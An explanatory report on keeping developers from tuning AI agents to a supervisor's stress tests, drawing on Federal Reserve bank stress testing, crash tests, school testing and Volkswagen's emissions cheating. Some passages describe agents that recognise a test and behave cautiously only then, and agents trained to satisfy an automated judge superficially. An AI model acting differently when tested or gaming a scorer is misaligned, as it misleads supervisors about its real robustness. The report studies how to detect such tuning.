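# Keeping developers from tuning AI agents to a supervisor's stress tests: secret, rotating and random scenarios

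## What a supervisory stress test of AI agents is, and how developers can tune to it

In a supervisory stress test, a public authority assesses how the firms it oversees would fare under severe but hypothetical conditions. Banking supervisors run such tests to judge whether banks could survive a deep recession or a market crash. Researchers and some officials have now raised the idea of similar tests for AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions of their own, such as placing orders or moving money. The supervisor, which can act on the test's result, would put many agents into a simulation together, expose them to trouble and see what they do.

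A developer who knows the test conditions beforehand can adjust an agent to handle exactly those and leave it as fragile as before in every other respect. Secret or random conditions make this harder, but they can also make a bad result look arbitrary and hard to challenge.

### The test in banking

A bank stress test starts from a scenario, one specified set of adverse conditions, such as unemployment rising to a certain level and house prices falling by a certain amount. A model then projects the bank's losses in that scenario. The supervisor subtracts the losses from the bank's capital, the owners' funds that absorb losses before creditors do, and compares the remainder with a required level.

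For loans, the core of the projection is a multiplication. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, set out the standard formula:

expected loss = probability of default × share of the loan lost on default × amount owed at default

Suppose a bank has lent $100 billion. In an ordinary year, 2 per cent of the loans default and the bank loses 40 per cent of each, so it expects to lose $0.8 billion. In the scenario, the model projects that 8 per cent will default and the bank will lose 50 per cent of each, or $4 billion in total. If the bank began with $10 billion of capital and earned nothing in the meantime, it would have $6 billion left, and it would fall short if the supervisor required $7 billion.

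Banks cover the ordinary $0.8 billion in losses through the interest they charge and the provisions they set aside, and they hold capital for losses beyond that. Nagaraj and Lee contrast stress testing with ordinary model validation, which checks that a model is accurate on average. A stress test concerns rare and extreme outcomes, for which recent data offer little guidance, so its results depend heavily on the choice of scenario and projection model. In 2025 and 2026, the Federal Reserve moved to open both its scenarios and its models to public comment.

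### Why test a population of agents

Much of this sequence also applies to AI agents. The supervisor writes a scenario, such as the failure of a large supplier, and runs the agents through it in a simulation. A scoring model, the rule or software that turns the agents' behaviour into a result, replaces the loss projection.

AI agents have no obvious equivalent of bank capital. Nagaraj and Lee argue that capital works in banking because it and losses are both measured in money, and because later income can make up for a monetary loss. Agents can cause harms with no common unit, such as a financial loss and a leak of private data, and some of their actions are irreversible. A supervisor would therefore have to require something else, perhaps a cap on the size of an agent's orders or the removal of its authority to make certain payments. The pass mark would also depend on judgement in a way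 that a capital ratio does not, because someone has to decide how to weigh different harms against each other.

A supervisor could apply all this to one agent at a time. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) provides a template in which a firm records testable claims about an agent's reliability, with supporting evidence, and users grade the agent by its autonomy, its field of operation, the kinds of action it can take and the controls around it. Supervisors could then compare agents from different institutions in common terms. But profiles of individual agents do not by themselves show whether the agents will all fail at the same time. That is a property of the agent population, meaning the many agents, often from different developers, that interact in a shared setting such as a market.

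One reason agents might fail together is a shared foundation model, the large general-purpose model on which developers build them. Nagaraj and Lee illustrate the effect with a calculation. Each agent causes an average harm of 0.15 through its own independent mistakes. In 3 per cent of episodes, a common shock, such as a faulty model update, adds a harm of 1 to every agent at once. Average harm is then 0.18 overall, but 0.75 in the worst 5 per cent of episodes, because the shock is present in three-fifths of them. Adding more agents does not lower the second figure, which was 0.752 in a simulation with 2,048 agents. If all the mistakes were independent, average harm in the worst episodes would get closer to the overall average as the population grew. A supervisor who tests agents one at a time could record the same average of 0.18 whether or not they share a common shock.

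Agents also react to each other. If each agent adds half of its peers' average behaviour to its own, the harm from a common shock doubles. Nagaraj and Lee then remove the shared model and let agents copy their peers more under stress than in calm conditions (60 per cent against 10 per cent). The worst 5 per cent of episodes average 0.29, against 0.17 overall. Running different models would not help here, because the agents already have nothing in common except the conditions in which they interact.

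It is not known whether real agents copy more under stress, and the two authors call the idea a conjecture. They cite a 2025 experiment in which Hansen and Lee had language models play a herding game that financial professionals had played earlier. The models followed their own private information 61 to 97 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 51 per cent for the humans, but models told to maximise profit began to copy when copying was profitable. Herding therefore depends partly on instructions, which the operator writes and could change shortly before a test.

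Messages between agents can also spread failures. In another of the paper's simulations, each compromised agent infects an average of 0.8 others through shared tools and credentials, and outbreaks die out. If agents can also persuade one another by message, that average rises by 0.4 and an outbreak can reach 31 per cent of the population. An operator who had checked only the technical links would have declared the system safe. All these numbers are illustrative, and the paper is preliminary and gives its authors' own views, not those of the Federal Reserve, where both work. The calculations show that such failures are possible, but not how likely they are.

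Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, reach a similar conclusion by simulating a market of 500 institutional investors, 1,000 traders who buy and sell at random, and one market maker over about 20 simulated years. When 10 per cent of the institutions used AI and their signals were weakly correlated (0.3), the largest fall in the market was 13.8 per cent. When 90 per cent used AI and the correlation was 0.7, it was 39.8 per cent. Meng and Chen describe everyday volatility as comparable across these settings, which would make a calm record poor evidence of safety, but they also report excess volatility 48.3 per cent above the baseline in the most extreme setting. They modelled the AI investors as equations that receive correlated signals and did not test any developer's actual agent.

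### Who has proposed such tests, and whether anyone runs one

Meng and Chen propose a Macroprudential AI Stress Test ("macroprudential" refers to the safety of the financial system as a whole, as opposed to that of one firm). Existing stress tests, they point out, use macroeconomic scenarios and do not cover the correlated failure of AI models. Their proposal has four parts:

- scenarios in which an extreme error hits the signal that all AI systems share;
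- a measure of how similar each pair of models is;
- scenarios with second-round effects, in which AI predictions move prices and the changed prices feed back into the predictions;
- capital surcharges for firms whose models are highly correlated with others.

They would also track an index calculated by multiplying AI's share of the market, the correlation between AI signals, and the strength of the feedback. They estimate these at 0.70, 0.60 and 0.28, which gives an index of about 0.12, but they are least certain about the feedback figure. The proposal is one paragraph long and leaves open who would write the scenarios and how much of them firms would see in advance.

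Nagaraj and Lee give a reason for supervisors to impose scenarios instead of deriving them from past incidents. In their model, most recorded cyber incidents come from attackers who want money and avoid the shared systems whose failure would bring everyone down. A test built on that record would leave out the attacker most dangerous to the system. They favour reverse stress testing, in which the analyst starts with a collapse and works back to the events that could cause it.

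No working example of a supervisory test of an agent population has come to light, though the Bank of England has begun related research. Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability, raised the idea of AI-specific stress tests in a speech in October 2024, and the Bank's Financial Policy Committee did so in April 2025, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *Банк Англии смоделировал обвал рынков из-за скоординированного поведения ИИ-агентов и другие риски*. In April 2026 Breeden wrote to Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank was working with international counterparts to understand how AI agents might affect trading. The testing would focus on herding that could amplify a sell-off, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*. The Insider reports that the simulations also explore remedies, such as writing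 public policy aims into the agents' objectives. Both accounts describe research into how trading agents might behave, and neither describes developers submitting agents and receiving a result.

The Bank's interest has grown since. In a June 2026 speech, *Agents of change*, Breeden described a financial system in which agents would transact for consumers and merchants and would devise and carry out trading strategies. In October the Bank was considering a stress test of AI's effect on the financial sector, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that a month later the Bank's Financial Policy Committee examined what could happen when many agents respond to similar information or interact across institutions.

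The Bank's firm commitment so far is narrower. It will include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 operational resilience stress test, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). That exercise assesses how financial institutions, rather than AI agents, would respond to sophisticated cyber incidents and the disruption that follows.

Researchers have stress-tested groups of agents on a small scale. *When Stress Becomes Signal* (de la Chica, Vera and Rodíguez, 2026) compared four designs with several cooperating roles and a single-agent baseline on questions about banking risk. It used 50 clean questions and 500 harder versions with contradictory evidence, too much material, ambiguous references or out-of-date figures. An automatic judge scored the answers, and quality fell by 31.8 to 35.4 per cent, depending on the design. The agents within a design worked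 together on one written answer, so the experiment offers little evidence about how rivals in a market would behave.

### What a developer could know in advance

The rest of this report uses a fictional example in which a supervisor tests the buying and selling agents of 12 developers in a simulated market. The supervisor has a pool of 40 scenario families. Each family is a type of adverse event, such as a supplier failure, false price data or a payment outage. The supervisor can generate many scenarios from one family by changing details like which supplier fails, when, and for how long. Each year it draws 8 of the 40 families at random and runs the agents through scenarios from those 8.

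A developer in this market might want to know several different things, and the supervisor can decide on each of them separately.

The supervisor might publish only the list of 40 scenario families, the 8 it has drawn, or every detail of the scenarios, down to the minute at which payments stop. De la Chica and colleagues published the average strength of each kind of stress and the random seed, the number from which their software generated the variations. Anyone who also had the software and the original questions could probably rebuild much of the test. Publishing these details is good scientific practice, but in a supervisory test it would reveal the questions to developers.

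A developer could know the supervisor's scoring model exactly and still not know what will happen in the simulation. Knowing the scoring model could still help the developer tune an agent to the test. In the Santander experiment, for example, the automatic judge deducts marks for ignoring a contradiction in the evidence. A developer who knew this could train an agent to mention every contradiction it finds and then carry on as if it had found none.

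A developer who knows the test date can also submit a specially cautious version of an agent, or change the agent's settings for that week. Keeping the date secret does not fully solve this, since some agents can recognise a test while taking it.

Finally, an agent's result depends on the other agents in the simulation. Suppose a developer learns that a rival's selling agent always cuts its prices after a payment outage. The developer can train its own buying agent to wait for the cut, and that agent will look resilient as long as the rival's agent is in the simulation. Banks can't tune to each other this way in a stress test that projects each bank's losses separately.

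### Preparation, tuning and accidental tuning

Supervisors want developers to prepare for a stress test, because a test that led nobody to improve an agent would be of limited use. Publishing the scenarios is one way to show developers what they should be ready for. But developers can raise a score either by improving the agent more generally or by tuning it to the scenarios in the test.

To prepare for the payment outage, one developer adds a rule that the agent places no new orders while confirmation of earlier payments is missing. The rule works for an outage of any length and also when a network connection drops. Another developer finds out that the outage in the test runs from 10:00 to 10:45 and has the agent stop trading between those times. Both agents pass the test, but only the first could also handle an outage in the afternoon.

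The second developer has tuned to the test, meaning it has changed the agent to do better on the expected scenarios without a matching gain under other stresses. This is a form of overfitting, the machine-learning term for a fit to particular examples that does not carry over to new ones. A supervisor can check for this with a held-out scenario, one that the developer has not seen before the test, such as the afternoon outage.

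Many real changes would fall somewhere between tuning and honest preparation. For example, a developer might add a rule that handles every payment outage and nothing else. If the supervisor takes a pass to mean only that the agent can handle payment outages, the rule is honest preparation. If the outage stands in for disruption in general, the rule makes the agent seem more robust than it is. The supervisor therefore needs to decide what a pass means before it can accuse anyone of tuning.

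Tuning could also do harm beyond the individual agent when many agents trade in the same market. Suppose all 12 developers see the same published scenario of false price data and respond with the same rule, to stop buying once prices move by 5 per cent. Each agent is now safer in that scenario, but a genuine price movement of 5 per cent would make every buying agent stop at once, the kind of joint failure the test is meant to find.

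Tuning can be deliberate or accidental. A developer tunes deliberately when it writes rules for known scenarios, or trains an agent on copies of them, to raise its score. Accidental tuning happens when test material gets into training data. Companies train foundation models on very large collections of text, which may include a supervisor's published scenarios, a consultant's worked solutions or an online discussion of last year's test. Records of earlier rounds can also get in if a developer trains the next version of its agents on their logs. The developer may never learn that this has happened, and one leak may raise the scores of several agents because several developers can build on the same foundation model.

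The developer's intention matters a great deal in deciding on a penalty but much less in interpreting the score, which overstates the agent's robustness whether or not the tuning was deliberate.

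## How the Federal Reserve opened its bank stress test

The US Federal Reserve runs an annual stress test of the largest banks in the country. For years it published the scenarios and kept most of its scoring model secret. In 2025 and 2026 it opened both to public comment, over the objections of one of its governors. Many of the arguments on each side also apply to tests of AI agents, but a developer only has to change software to tune to a test, while a bank has to rearrange its balance sheet.

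### Published scenarios and secret models

Congress required the tests in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after the financial crisis. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), the notice that proposed the reform, describes what banks could see before the change. They learned each year's scenarios by 15 February, and the Fed published each bank's projected losses, revenue and capital in June. From 2013 the Fed also explained in a policy statement how it designs the scenarios. It first sets a path for unemployment, based on American recessions since the Second World War, and then chooses paths for output and other measures that are consistent with it.

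Banks saw the scenario in February, too late to improve their results by selling the loans that would do badly in it. The test applied the scenario to the balance sheet each bank had held on 31 December, which the Fed calls the jump-off date.

The models that turned a scenario into losses stayed largely secret. Daniel Tarullo, then the Fed governor in charge of bank supervision, warned in 2016 that full disclosure would let firms game the system. Suppose the Fed's model projects losses of 6 per cent on one kind of business loan and 4 per cent on another, but in a real recession both would lose 6 per cent. A bank that knows the model's projections can move $50 billion from the first kind to the second, which lowers its projected losses by $1 billion but leaves its real risk the same. If other banks do the same, the industry crowds into loans whose risk the model underestimates.

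In 2019 the Fed disclosed more about its models, publishing some information about their structure and a list of the key variables behind each one's results, according to *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability*, a 2025 memo by Fed staff (Aiken, Williams and colleagues). The Fed still kept the equations secret.

In 2020 the Fed began to use the results to set part of each bank's capital requirement, the stress capital buffer:

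stress capital buffer = starting capital ratio − lowest projected capital ratio + four quarters of planned dividends

Each term is a percentage of the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. Suppose a bank starts with a capital ratio of 12 per cent, falls to 9.2 per cent at the worst point of the scenario, and plans dividends worth 0.5 per cent. It must then hold a buffer of 3.3 per cent on top of the ordinary minimum. For a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, a difference of 0.1 percentage points in the projection changes the requirement by $1 billion. Banks therefore had a strong interest in how the models worked, whether to plan ahead, find errors or game the test.

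### The lawsuit and the reform

On 23 December 2024 the Fed announced that it would seek public comment on changes to the test. The title of its press release attributed the decision to an "evolving legal landscape" and to changes in administrative law (cited in Federal Reserve, 2025). Banking trade groups sued the next day in a federal court in Ohio. They claimed that the Fed had broken the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how US agencies make rules, by setting binding requirements through models and scenarios without taking public comment on them.

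Michelle Bowman, who became the Fed's vice chair for supervision in 2025, later said she was disappointed that the Board had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable", according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*. The Fed therefore changed course largely in response to legal risk. This does not show that it had come to think Tarullo was wrong about gaming.

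The full proposal of 24 October 2025 covered the models, the method for designing scenarios, and the draft scenarios for 2026. The Board approved it six to one, with Governor Michael Barr dissenting, according to American Banker's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*. In the notice, the Fed also asked for views on an even more open arrangement, in which it would translate its models into legal text and write them into its regulations.

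The 2026 scenarios were the first that the Fed opened to public comment. Six trade associations called parts of the draft "overly severe" and asked the Fed to keep to risks that banks could plausibly face, as FindKnowDo's *Associations Ask Fed to Recalibrate "Overly Severe" 2026 Stress Test Scenarios* reports. The Fed made few changes. It updated the figures for new data, kept the main scenario's story and severity, and reduced the market shocks for certain mortgage-backed securities and commodities, according to the Federal Reserve's *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test Publications*.

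In the final version, which the Federal Reserve (2026) released on 4 February, unemployment rises by nearly 5.5 percentage points to 10 per cent, house prices fall by about 30 per cent and commercial property prices fall by 39 per cent. The Fed said its changes to the market shock would treat similar exposures more consistently and make the shock more plausible. The changes also made the shock milder. One round of comments is too little to show whether pressure from banks will weaken the scenarios over time, but the groups that asked for milder scenarios represent the firms whose capital depends on them.

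On the same day, the Board decided to leave every bank's buffer unchanged until 2027. Bowman explained that waiting would let the Fed use public comments to correct any deficiencies in its models before using them to set new requirements. Barr dissented. He argued in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (Barr, 2026) that putting the models out for comment would make the tests stagnate, and that the freeze showed this was already happening.

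The record gives him some support. The Fed had planned to use its revised models in the 2026 test, but it gave the public an extra month to comment, until 21 February, and ran the test largely on the 2025 models, according to its *2026 February Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026). Even the most recent results used to set the frozen buffers start from December 2024 balance sheets. But the Fed was opening all of its models at once, and a typical year should bring fewer changes and a shorter delay.

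In the 2026 test, whose results came out in June, the banks' combined capital fell by less than in any test since the Fed reformed the process in 2020, according to *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026). The Fed gives other causes for the small decline, and no bank's capital requirement depended on the result, so it is not proof that banks gamed the test.

The Board adopted the final rules on 30 September 2026, again by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). On 3 December the trade groups told the court they were dropping their case (Hill, 2026, *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*). Their withdrawal leaves open whether a US supervisor may set binding requirements with a secret model.

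### What banks can now see, and when

The final rules largely follow the 2025 proposal, according to the Federal Reserve (2026; summarised in Portuguese in TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*). One rule commits the Fed to seek comment every year on the scenarios and on any material changes to the models. It also sets the models for the 2027 test and adjusts the calendar, but the dates below come from the proposal.

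| | Before the reform | Under the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Final version by 15 February, with no comment period | Draft around 15 October, at least 30 days for comment, final version by 15 February |
| Method for designing scenarios | Published guides for unemployment and house prices | Guides for seven more variables and a published model for the rest |
| Loss and revenue models | General description and key variables | Equations, variables, coefficients, assumptions and limitations, updated every year |
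| Material changes to the models | Internal review | Public comment before the Fed uses them |
| Jump-off date | 31 December | 30 September |

On that timetable, the draft scenarios for 2027 would be due in mid-October 2026 and the final ones by 15 February 2027. Banks can expect the level of detail given in the 2026 round, for which the Federal Reserve posted the draft and final scenarios as data files, the individual market shocks as spreadsheets, and its review of the comments it received, all on its *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Tests 2026* page.

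The change of jump-off date, when the Fed records banks' loans for the test, affects how far a bank can tune. Fed staff proposed moving it from 31 December to 30 September to make room for the comment period. With the December date, banks would see the draft scenario in October and could rearrange their loans before the Fed recorded them. They had that opportunity in the 2026 cycle, when the draft appeared about ten weeks before the jump-off date. Moving the date to September puts it before the draft again. A supervisor of AI agents could do the same by taking a fixed copy of every agent before publishing the scenarios.

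The order gives less protection if banks can predict the scenario. The main scenario has 28 variables. Under the proposal, a guide describes how high or low a variable will go, when it will get there and what path it will take. The new guides cover share prices, commercial property prices, market volatility, two government bond yields, and the extra interest that investors demand on corporate bonds and mortgages. The Fed also publishes the economic model that produces output, inflation and short-term interest rates. A bank with the guides, the model and current economic data could make a fair estimate of the next scenario before the draft appears. The 2013 policy statement left some room for surprise by letting the Fed add unusual risks to the standard recession.

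The models themselves may change from year to year, and the Fed has to seek comment only if a change is material. The proposal defined a model change as a new model or a conceptual change to an existing one. By the Fed's own estimate, such a change would be material if it could do either of the following:

- move any bank's projected capital ratio by at least 0.2 percentage points;
- move the ratios of all the banks by at least 0.1 percentage points on average, ignoring the direction.

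A new credit-card model that lowered one bank's projected ratio from 9.2 to 9.0 per cent would therefore need public comment. A change that raised the ratios of half the banks by 0.1 points and lowered the rest by the same amount would also need comment, even though the average would not change. The Fed would list smaller changes in its annual documentation and could use them immediately.

Staff proposed to estimate these effects with the previous year's scenario and data. A new model for a risk that barely featured in that scenario might therefore count as a small change, even if it had a large effect on the coming test. The Fed could then respond quickly to some new risks, but it could also make some important changes without public comment.

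### Two market shocks and the choice of date

Banks with large trading operations face an extra component, the global market shock, which is a set of sudden changes in prices and interest rates. The Fed applies it to the positions a bank holds on one day, the as-of date. Under the final rules, the Fed will apply two such shocks to each of these banks every year and count the one that causes it the larger loss.

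Suppose a bank loses $6 billion in the first shock and $4 billion in the second. Its result is the larger loss, $6 billion. If the bank then buys protection that cuts its loss in the first shock to $3 billion, its result improves by only $2 billion, because the $4 billion loss in the second shock is now the larger one. To improve its result further, the bank has to reduce its losses in both shocks. The Fed can still miss a danger that neither shock contains, and different banks' results may come from different shocks, which makes them harder to compare.

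The second shock may also make results steadier. Suppose a bank's losses in the two shocks vary independently from year to year, with the same average and the same bell-shaped spread. The larger of the two losses is, on average, a little over half a standard deviation higher than the loss from a single shock, and it varies about 17 per cent less from year to year. Both effects weaken if the shocks tend to hurt the same positions, and strengthen if the Fed designs them as opposites.

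The as-of date matters because trading positions can change within hours. A bank that knew the date in advance could cut its riskiest positions for a day and rebuild them afterwards. Before the reform, the Fed could choose any date from 1 October to 1 March. The proposal would have widened the range to a year, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025). Staff wanted the test to capture market risks at different times of year. The wider range would also make the date harder to guess, as long as banks learned it only after it had passed.

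The supervisor of the 12 developers' agents could similarly choose a past date and test the version of each agent that was running then. It would need reliable records of which version ran when.

### Averaging two years

The second final rule changes how the Fed uses the results to set a bank's stress capital buffer. The Fed will average the bank's results from its two most recent annual tests, provided the bank took part in both. If a bank's capital ratio falls by 2 percentage points in the 2027 test and by 3 points in the 2028 test, its buffer in 2028 will reflect a fall of 2.5 points.

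The Fed's first proposal, in April 2025, would have started averaging immediately, combining the 2025 results with those from 2024 (Federal Reserve, 2025). The final rule starts averaging in 2028, so that both years' results come from models the public has had a chance to comment on.

Averaging spreads the reward for tuning over two years but doesn't remove it. If tuning improves a bank's result by 1 point in 2028, its requirement falls by half a point in 2028 and another half a point in 2029. A real deterioration also takes two years to show fully in the requirement.

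The Fed expects its changes together to reduce the year-to-year volatility of capital requirements by about 50 per cent without materially changing the total requirement. The new buffers have no track record yet to check this forecast against.

### The case for disclosure

Bowman complained that the old test had limited transparency, unreasonable swings from year to year and no meaningful way to appeal, Volkova reports in *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*. These problems need different remedies. A supervisor can reduce the swings by averaging, without publishing its equations, so the old test's volatility is a good argument for the second rule but a weaker one for opening the models.

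Disclosure is more useful for appeals, because a bank that disagrees with its result can make a specific objection only if it knows how the Fed calculated it. For example, Fed staff proposed changing how the models project revenue, because the projections were sensitive to a bank's recent performance and a single unusual year could affect its projected income under stress. A bank that saw only the final projection might suspect this kind of fault but could not identify the equation responsible.

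Paul Kupiec, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, raises the more basic objection that nobody outside the Fed can check whether a secret model is accurate, so the public has to take its results on trust. Fed staff did validate the models internally, but outsiders can bring different data and assumptions and have less reason to defend the Fed's existing approach. Aiken and colleagues list feedback from academics, financial analysts and banks among the benefits of disclosure.

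Two new provisions in the final framework arose from the comments, according to *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms* (Campbell, 2026).

Staff also expected disclosure to help banks plan, because a bank would know better how a change in its business would affect its capital requirement. This benefit is hard to separate from the danger that Tarullo described, because a bank that can calculate how much capital a new line of lending would need can use the same calculation to find loans whose risk the model underestimates.

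### The case against

Barr has argued against the reform since before the Fed proposed it. In a September 2025 speech in Washington, *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025), he credited the stress test with helping to raise large banks' capital ratios from 5 per cent to 12 per cent or more since the financial crisis, and with improving how they manage their risks. According to GARP (2026), an association of risk professionals, he also argued that advocates of transparency overlooked how much the Fed already disclosed.

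His dissent from the final rules was stronger. According to TNOnline, he said they would significantly weaken the test and therefore the banks' resilience. He feared the country would come to rely on a test that lacks credibility and can no longer show whether the largest banks have enough capital.

Fed staff who prepared the reform acknowledged some of the same dangers. Aiken and colleagues warn that publishing the models could contribute to a "model monoculture", in which banks come to measure risk as the Fed does and miss the same risks. They also warn that the comment process could delay important changes while risks build up in areas where the test understates them. These two problems could reinforce each other, since banks gain most from crowding into such an area if they know that the Fed cannot correct its model quickly.

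Among AI agents, a published scoring model could lead all 12 developers to the same responses, just as a published scenario could.

Supporters of the reform say examiners can deal with gaming. GARP quotes a supervisor who says the Fed will closely monitor changes in banks' portfolios and act to make sure they hold enough capital. Monitoring would catch a bank that suddenly sells most of one kind of loan, but it would be less effective against gradual change. A bank that gradually moves into lending with a low capital requirement may be gaming the test, or it may be doing the planning that staff want disclosure to encourage. Examiners would need a measure of risk other than the published model to tell the difference.

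The Fed may have a way to check whether a good result in the public test holds up elsewhere. Bowman said the Fed also intends to use its stress testing to privately inform supervisors of possible weaknesses, according to *Fed's Bowman says changes to bank stress test coming soon* (Schroeder, 2026). She wanted examiners to compare their findings with those of the banks' own internal tests. This private work could provide the check if it used scenarios or models that banks had not seen.

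Barr favours another way to reduce the incentive to tune. He wants a stress test that does not set capital requirements, combined with higher minimum requirements for all large banks and supervisory discretion over risks particular to one bank, according to American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks*. A bank would then gain less by tuning to the test, and the Fed could change its models without immediately changing any bank's requirement. But capital would follow each bank's measured risk less closely, and more would depend on examiners' judgement, which banks may find as hard to challenge as a secret model.

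## Finding out whether developers have tuned to the test

To tell a robust agent from a tuned one, the supervisor needs to test the agent again under conditions the developer did not prepare for. If the agent does worse on the second test, the supervisor still has to rule out explanations other than tuning, such as bad luck or a harder test. Crash-test engineers, education researchers, emissions testers and bank economists have all faced this problem.

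### Changing a detail of the test

One check is to repeat the test with one change that should barely affect a robust product. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US body funded by car insurers, did this with its small overlap crash test, introduced in 2012. In that test, a car hits a barrier at 40 miles per hour with only a quarter of its width, as if its front corner had struck a tree. IIHS ran the test only on the driver's side, because every car has a driver but many carry no passenger. Manufacturers changed the structure of 97 vehicles in response, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned a good rating.

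IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports passenger-side crash tests of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings. Only one performed well enough for a good rating. Three were acceptable, two marginal and one poor. In the poor one, a Toyota RAV4, the structure was pushed in up to 13 inches further than in the driver-side test, and the door opened.

Tuning does not explain all of these differences. The difference for two of the cars was small enough to be normal variation between crashes. Cars are also not quite symmetrical, since the parts that hold the steering wheel and pedals may brace the driver's footwell. But neither explanation easily accounts for a difference of 13 inches, and another comparison makes them even less likely. IIHS also crashed the RAV4 and a Honda CR-V on the passenger side in an older test, which uses 40 per cent of the car's width, and found little difference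 between the two sides. Countries that drive on the left run that older test on the other side of the car, which gave manufacturers with a global design a reason to strengthen both sides, but only IIHS ran the small overlap test.

Two cars are a small control group, but a supervisor of AI agents could use the same design. The supervisor would make the same change to a second test that developers had no reason to tune to, and see whether the difference disappeared.

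The manufacturers had not necessarily done anything wrong, since IIHS had encouraged them to improve the driver's side first if that let them protect more drivers sooner. But some were slow to improve the passenger's side. The Truth About Cars' *Latest IIHS Crash Tests* (2018) reports that Ford reinforced only the driver's side of its Escape for the 2017 model year. An IIHS engineer gave disparities like this as the reason for rating the passenger's side too. After IIHS began doing so, five of seven small SUVs in one batch earned good passenger-side ratings, according to AutoGuide's *IIHS Evaluates Seven Small SUVs in New Crash Test* (2018). The five were different models from those in the 2016 study, so the figures do not show how much any one car improved.

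### Replacing a familiar test

A larger change can reveal tuning that a small one misses. In the late 1980s, a large, poor urban school district in the United States replaced one commercial multiple-choice test with another. Researchers later called the first Test C and the second Test B. The district published each school's results, and schools felt pressure to do well.

The scores were grade equivalents, in which 3.7 is the level of an average pupil in the spring of third grade and each 0.1 is about a month of schooling. In mathematics, the typical school scored 4.25 on Test C in 1986, dropped to 3.7 when Test B replaced it, and climbed back to 4.3 by 1990. That year, for *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) gave Test C to 840 third-graders in 36 schools. The typical school scored 3.83, four months below the 1986 result. Adjusted for more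 recent national norms, the score was 3.7, six months below that year's Test B result.

Pupils might have tried less hard on a test that did not count. To check this, the researchers gave about 135 pupils a parallel form of Test B, with the same format but different questions, a few weeks after the official test. Their scores were within one month of the official ones. Poor motivation should have lowered these scores, although practice on the first test could have hidden some of the effect. Changes in the pupil population could not explain the overall fall either, because average minority enrolment had barely changed.

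The researchers also wrote a third test, which covered the same material as Test B but included open-ended questions. These are harder, so the researchers used results from two other districts to put the scores on a common scale. Pupils still did seven months worse in mathematics on the third test than on Test B.

The evidence was weaker in reading, where the typical school did about as well on Test C as on Test B in 1990. *Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of this line of research, also objects that neither the district nor the tests were identified, which makes the result hard for outsiders to check. The researchers had promised the district confidentiality. Another district had pulled out weeks before testing because of the political risk.

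Pupils did just as well on the parallel form, which had new questions of a familiar kind, as on the official test. The gap appeared only on a different test, which suggests that schools had prepared pupils for Test B's style and content rather than for particular questions. Similarly, a supervisor who changed only the time and length of a payment outage might find no gap in the performance of an agent that could handle every payment outage and little else. To detect that kind of tuning, the supervisor would need to use a scenario family that developers did not expect.

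Researchers can also look for tuning within a single test. Jennings and Bearak (2014), in *Teaching to the Test in the NCLB Era*, analysed individual questions from the tests of three US states. Some skills appeared year after year and others almost never did. Pupils did better on questions about skills that had made up a larger share of earlier tests, which suggests that teachers concentrated on them. But states may test some skills often because they matter most, and good teachers would then spend more time on them anyway. A supervisor who found that agents did best in the most frequently drawn scenario families would face the same ambiguity.

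### Comparing the test with real operation

New scenarios do not help if the agent can detect that it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example of a product that behaved well only during the test.

Thompson, Carder and colleagues at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads (*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, 2014). Two were Volkswagens that met the legal limit for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times.

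Road driving can be harder on an engine than a laboratory cycle, with steeper hills and sharper acceleration. But the third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit on the road, which is some evidence that harder driving didn't fully explain the other two cars' results. Volkswagen at first blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions. Regulators kept testing and withheld approval for its 2016 diesel models, and in September 2015 the company admitted that its software could recognise a laboratory test. The software used signals such as speed and steering wheel position, and turned the emission controls fully on only during a test. Road measurements had revealed the gap in emissions, but establishing its cause took further investigation and the company's admission.

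Keeping the laboratory's test schedule secret would not have stopped Volkswagen from cheating, because its software only had to distinguish a laboratory from a road. Similarly, an AI agent that recognises a simulated market could behave cautiously in both published and held-out scenarios. The gap between its public and hidden scores would then be close to zero, even though both scores overstated its robustness.

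The supervisor of the 12 developers' agents could check for tuning by comparing each agent's real orders with its simulated ones. Suppose a real payment outage lasts 20 minutes and the supervisor recreates it in the simulation. If 11 agents behave much the same in both, but one traded through the real outage and stopped trading in the simulated one, that agent deserves an investigation. If all 12 behave differently, the simulation is probably a poor copy of the market.

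This method works best for ordinary disruptions. Severe events are rare, and an agent that handles a 20-minute outage without having been tuned to the test may still fail in one that lasts a day. For a fair comparison, the supervisor would also have to recreate the other agents' orders.

### Comparing forecasts with outcomes

After a severe event, the supervisor can compare what happened with what the stress test predicted. The regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy and guarantee US mortgages, published its stress test model in full and from 2002 used it to set a capital requirement for them. The test did not reveal how short of capital the companies were before the government took control of both in September 2008. They eventually drew nearly $190 billion of public money.

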